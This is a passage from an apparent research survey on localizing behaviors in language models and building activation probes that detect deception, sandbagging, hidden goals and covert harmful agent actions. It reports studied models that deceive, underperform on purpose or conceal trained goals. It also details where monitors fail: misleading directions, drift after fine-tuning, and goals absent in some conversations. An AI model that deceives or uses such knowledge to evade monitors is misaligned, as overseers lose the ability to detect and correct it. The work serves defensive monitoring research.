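A fixed pass mark prevents the researcher from adjusting the standard afterward, but a single run can fall above or below it. The pass mark was a 50% reduction in the overseer's workload, and Phi-4's localized edit reduced it by 28%, 49.5% and 72% in three runs.

Random locations are a weak control if there are too few of them. If a fifth of all heads would work, as in Alpaca-7B, three random heads have about an even chance of including none of them. It takes 14 heads to bring that chance below 5%. Poor tuning can also make a random location look worse than it is. Wang and Veitch used a learning rate 20 times as high for a single head as for all heads. If the random locations do equally well, that shows only that location makes little difference to control. The model may still compute the behavior at the proposed site, which ablation can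 test.

One test of side effects can miss damage that another reveals. After the edit for sexual content, Llama-3.1-8B lost less than one point on a test of general knowledge but 8.5 points on a test of following instructions. The most revealing tests are often close to the target behavior. Gemma's localized edit eliminated every unnecessary question, but only the ambiguous requests revealed that the model had stopped asking questions altogether. A low score after an edit is evidence of damage only if the unedited model scored higher. LLaDA gave the right answer on 19% of prompts about neighboring facts after Park and Jo's edits, compared with 18% before.

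Rephrasing the prompt reveals edits that depend on its exact wording. LLaDA gave the new answer to 91% of the original prompts but only 56% of rephrased ones, and Dream's rate fell from 97% to 51%. Even a good score on the rephrased prompts can be misleading, because they keep the subject's exact wording. They don't test whether the edit still works when the prompt uses another name for the same university, or whether the model draws the right conclusions from the new fact.

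Further training tests whether an edit removed the old behavior or only covered it up. In the example with heads A and B, an edit to B leaves A still pushing toward the false answer. If later training weakens B's contribution, the false answers will come back. But the behavior could also return quickly because the model is learning it afresh. The fairest comparison is with a model that never had the behavior, given the same training. Researchers rarely have such a model unless they insert the knowledge themselves, as in *LACUNA*, and keep a copy of the model from before. If the behavior doesn't return, the training may have been too short or too mild to disturb the edit.

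## Using localization to design monitors

Monitoring a behavior requires less localization than editing it. A monitor only has to detect a signal that is present whenever the behavior occurs, and such a signal can exist even when the computation behind the behavior is spread across the network. The monitor is usually a probe, which takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations it reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google has deployed in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

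### Readable traces and causal roles

Suppose $d$ is 1 when a model is about to deceive and −1 when it isn't. Each of 200 heads adds $0.05d$ to the residual stream along a direction $u$, which later layers use to choose the answer. One neuron then copies the total onto a perpendicular direction $v$, which no later unit reads:

$$h = 10d\,u + 10d\,v + \text{everything else}$$

If nothing else varies along $u$ or $v$, a probe on either one detects deception perfectly. The computation is widely distributed, since each head supplies 0.5% of the signal, but its trace along $u$ is one-dimensional. The trace along $v$ is just as easy to read, but removing it changes nothing, so it has no causal role.

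A monitor could use $v$ as long as the neuron kept copying. If further training stopped the copying, the model would deceive as before, but the monitor would miss it. So a signal doesn't need a causal role to be useful for detection, but having one is a reason to expect the signal to last.

Real models also have directions that detect something without controlling it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two perfectly. But pushing activations along the difference between the average activations for real and invented places made the model invent more answers rather than fewer. A second direction also separated real from invented places almost perfectly, and its cosine with the first was only 0.11. Since many directions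 can detect the same thing, the one a probe finds is weak evidence about which one the model uses. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) similarly reports that steering along the directions of hallucination probes corrected none of the errors.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer incorrectly when judging whether statements were true or false. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features.

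Those figures probably overstate the gap between the probe and the model. The first ranking didn't account for how active each feature was, so features that rarely contribute to the probe's score could rank high. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to the score, ablating them flipped 17.6% of the answers, more than ablating the shared features did.

The best place to detect deception can also differ from the best place to find a direction that controls it. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in scenarios that gave it an incentive, but no instruction, to deceive. Probes on the response tokens had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on deceptive and honest responses) of 93%, while probes on the last token of the prompt had 53%, barely better than guessing.

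Yet directions computed at that last prompt token worked best for steering. In scenarios that encouraged the model to omit facts, a judge's average deception score was 50 out of 100 without steering. It fell to 14 when Luikham steered against the direction and rose to 88 when he steered along it. Averaging over many prompts may reveal a difference too small to classify any single prompt. The model may also not have decided yet, as in the reasoning traces where it committed to deception partway through. The experiment shows where to compute a direction, but because Luikham steered at every token, it can't locate the decision itself.

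### Missing information or the wrong direction

When a probe fails on a new kind of deception, the activations may lack the information, or the probe may be reading the wrong direction. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested both explanations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on two sets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They used ROC-AUC to measure how well the probe ranked deceptive responses above honest ones.

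The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then restricted the activations to the first 100 principal components of the role-playing data and trained new probes on each target. The new probes scored 0.936 and 0.950 on insider trading and 0.869 on sandbagging, so those 100 dimensions contained the information needed to separate the responses.

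A small example shows how a probe can miss information that is there. Suppose deception always shifts coordinate $x$ by two standard deviations, and in role-play it also shifts $y$ by ten, perhaps because deceptive characters speak more theatrically. If the noise in the two coordinates is normal, independent and equally large, the best score for role-play is

$$s = x + 5y$$

In a new setting where deception shifts only $x$, this score has an AUROC of 0.61, because noise in $y$ obscures the signal in $x$. A probe that used $x$ alone would have an AUROC of 0.92.

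The target-trained probes could have relied on cues specific to insider trading or sandbagging, so their high scores don't prove that such a shared $x$ exists. Yoo and Skapars got better evidence by fitting the probe's weights only to role-playing data and using labeled target examples to choose its input components. With 8 to 15 components on average, AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging. The probe had therefore learned something from role-play that transferred once the misleading components were excluded.

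Finding those components without target labels is harder. When a language model picked 19 of them from descriptions, the same two scores rose to 0.881 and 0.662. These results cover one model and one training set.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and to tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. On conversations with rivals, that probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, which means it ranked almost every pair backward. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as much training data, and the bit was easy to recover because the prompt stated it outright. But someone who saw only the first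 score might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

### One probe or several

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for matching probes to particular kinds of deception. They gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements under pairs of system prompts, one honest and one deceptive, and trained probes to tell the two apart. Some pairs described deception in general, while others targeted one of 16 types, such as bluffing or concealment. They tested the probes on ten datasets.

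| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic prompt pair | 0.689 on average |
| Best single probe | 0.721 on average |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 on average |
| Probe trained on the dataset itself | at least 0.993 on nine of ten |

On a set of lies told under pressure, the generic probe scored 0.374 and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On sandbagging, the generic probe scored 0.518 and a probe for concealment scored 0.657. Different probes worked better for different types of dishonesty, but even the higher scores are too low for a useful monitor.

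The average of 0.797 is also biased upward, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each dataset's best probe after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on half the data, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time. Choosing a probe by name was less reliable. On synthetic examples of each type, the probe named for that type was among the top three for only 8 of the 16 types. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tried the more varied training data on 31 models, and the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

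The strongest evidence for a single probe comes from *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), who built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks, labeled by whether the model stated something it had reason to believe was false. They trained probes on about 153,000 of the transcripts, then tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

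Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false-alarm rate in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did. These rates are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers set the thresholds on the test data, and the agents were following instructions to pursue the hidden task.

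The two studies are compatible. Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on a single contrast and about 200 facts, while the larger dataset covers many kinds of falsehood. Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data. A designer with broad data should therefore probably start with one probe, and add a specialized one only for a known threat that the first probe misses. Extra probes also add false alarms. If 16 probes each had a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors were independent, about 15% of honest conversations would trigger at least one of them.

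### Layers and tokens

The choice of layer seems to affect a probe's performance far less than the choice of system prompts used to train it. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, the layer explained 2.7% of the variance in performance, while the prompt pair explained 70.6%. But they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31. A probe at a much earlier layer might read the residual stream before the model has computed anything relevant, and patching can help rule that out.

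Reading several layers avoids having to pick one. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. For most large models, their simpler probes did about as well as the complex ones. The exception was Kimi K3, where probes that read many tokens scored 0.98 and those that read only the last token scored 0.89 and 0.94.

Averaging over every token in a long input can also dilute a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues reduced this dilution by using the highest-scoring token or short window instead. To catch deception that develops during a response, the monitor has to keep scoring as the model writes.

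### Examples for validation

A probe can do perfectly on familiar examples and still fail in use. In one of Jayabahu's tests, two probes both had perfect accuracy on new conversations with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. A validation set should therefore include:

- deception of types missing from the training data
- honest responses that resemble deception, such as fiction, which Natarajan and colleagues' generic probe often flagged
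- cases where the truth differs from the answer the situation calls for
- models that learned to deceive in training, as well as models following a prompt

Cooney and colleagues show why the last item matters. They fine-tuned models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only responses where the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The median balanced accuracy of a standard deception probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores.

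Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better on eight models of this kind, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Their probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. The lowest score was 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at math. They argue that, when asked, this model may not believe it has the hidden goal, and the score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behavior.

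### Thresholds and false alarms

AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one or two. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of deceptive cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 19% at a 1% rate.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a worse case, in which a probe predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.922 on individual attempts, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, it caught none of 38 positive cases. Each task had up to ten attempts, and a false alarm on any of them counted against the limit, so the threshold had to be higher.

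Setting a strict threshold takes many honest examples. If a designer sets it at the highest score among $m$ independent examples, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. Being 95% confident that the rate is below 5% therefore takes 59 examples, while 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. The guarantee also requires honest conversations in deployment to resemble those examples. Two of Gao's other monitors had thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms but produced 19% and 20%.

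The designer also has to decide whether the false-alarm rate applies to each check or to the whole task. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, ten checks would interrupt 40% of honest tasks. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which studies agents that leak information, a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate per call flagged 59% of episodes at least once. A stricter threshold set for whole episodes caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak. The looser threshold could suit a monitor that sends single calls for review, but not one that halts the agent. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds for whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

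Small mistakes in this step can change the results considerably. Cooney and colleagues found that the code for a well-known deception probe set the threshold using individual token scores, although the probe classified responses by their average score. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on one dataset from 96% to 73%.

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. If a share $\pi$ of conversations is deceptive, and the monitor flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of honest ones, the probability that a flagged conversation is deceptive is

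$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 100 of a million conversations are deceptive. Three possible thresholds for a hypothetical monitor might give these results:

| False-alarm rate | Deceptive conversations caught | Honest conversations flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 17% |

No threshold in the table both catches most of the deception and keeps false alarms rare. A second monitor that uses more compute can help. If it confirmed 90% of the deceptive conversations flagged in the first row and cleared 99% of the honest ones, 81 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain. This estimate is optimistic, because the second monitor may also have more trouble with the honest conversations that the probe wrongly flagged.

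Kramár and colleagues use a similar arrangement with two thresholds. The probe clears low-scoring requests and flags high-scoring ones, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large.

### Are compact signals easier to oversee?

When a signal is confined to a few dimensions, a probe can read it at every token with little compute, and researchers can test whether the signal has a causal role. The probe may also be easier to repair than a complex monitor. The opposing view is that a compact signal is a single point of failure. If a model update changes the direction that encodes the signal, a fixed probe no longer detects it, and the probe's low scores look the same as those for an honest model.

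Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties, including harmful requests and private information, on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then modified the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

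The information usually survived, since probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which required no new labels, fixed all 111 failures on which Duan tested repairs. These results favor compact signals, as long as developers check their probes after every round of fine-tuning. The probes that separated their classes best before the updates failed least often. Large drops occurred in 8% of tests of the best probe and 57% of tests of the worst, so a wide initial margin may matter as much as the number of dimensions.

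Realignment can't help when the signal is absent from the conversation being monitored. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their probe caught 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When free users asked about the same hidden goal, it flagged only 2% of the denials, so an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have caught almost none of them. The probe may have missed them because the model didn't represent itself as having the goal in those conversations.
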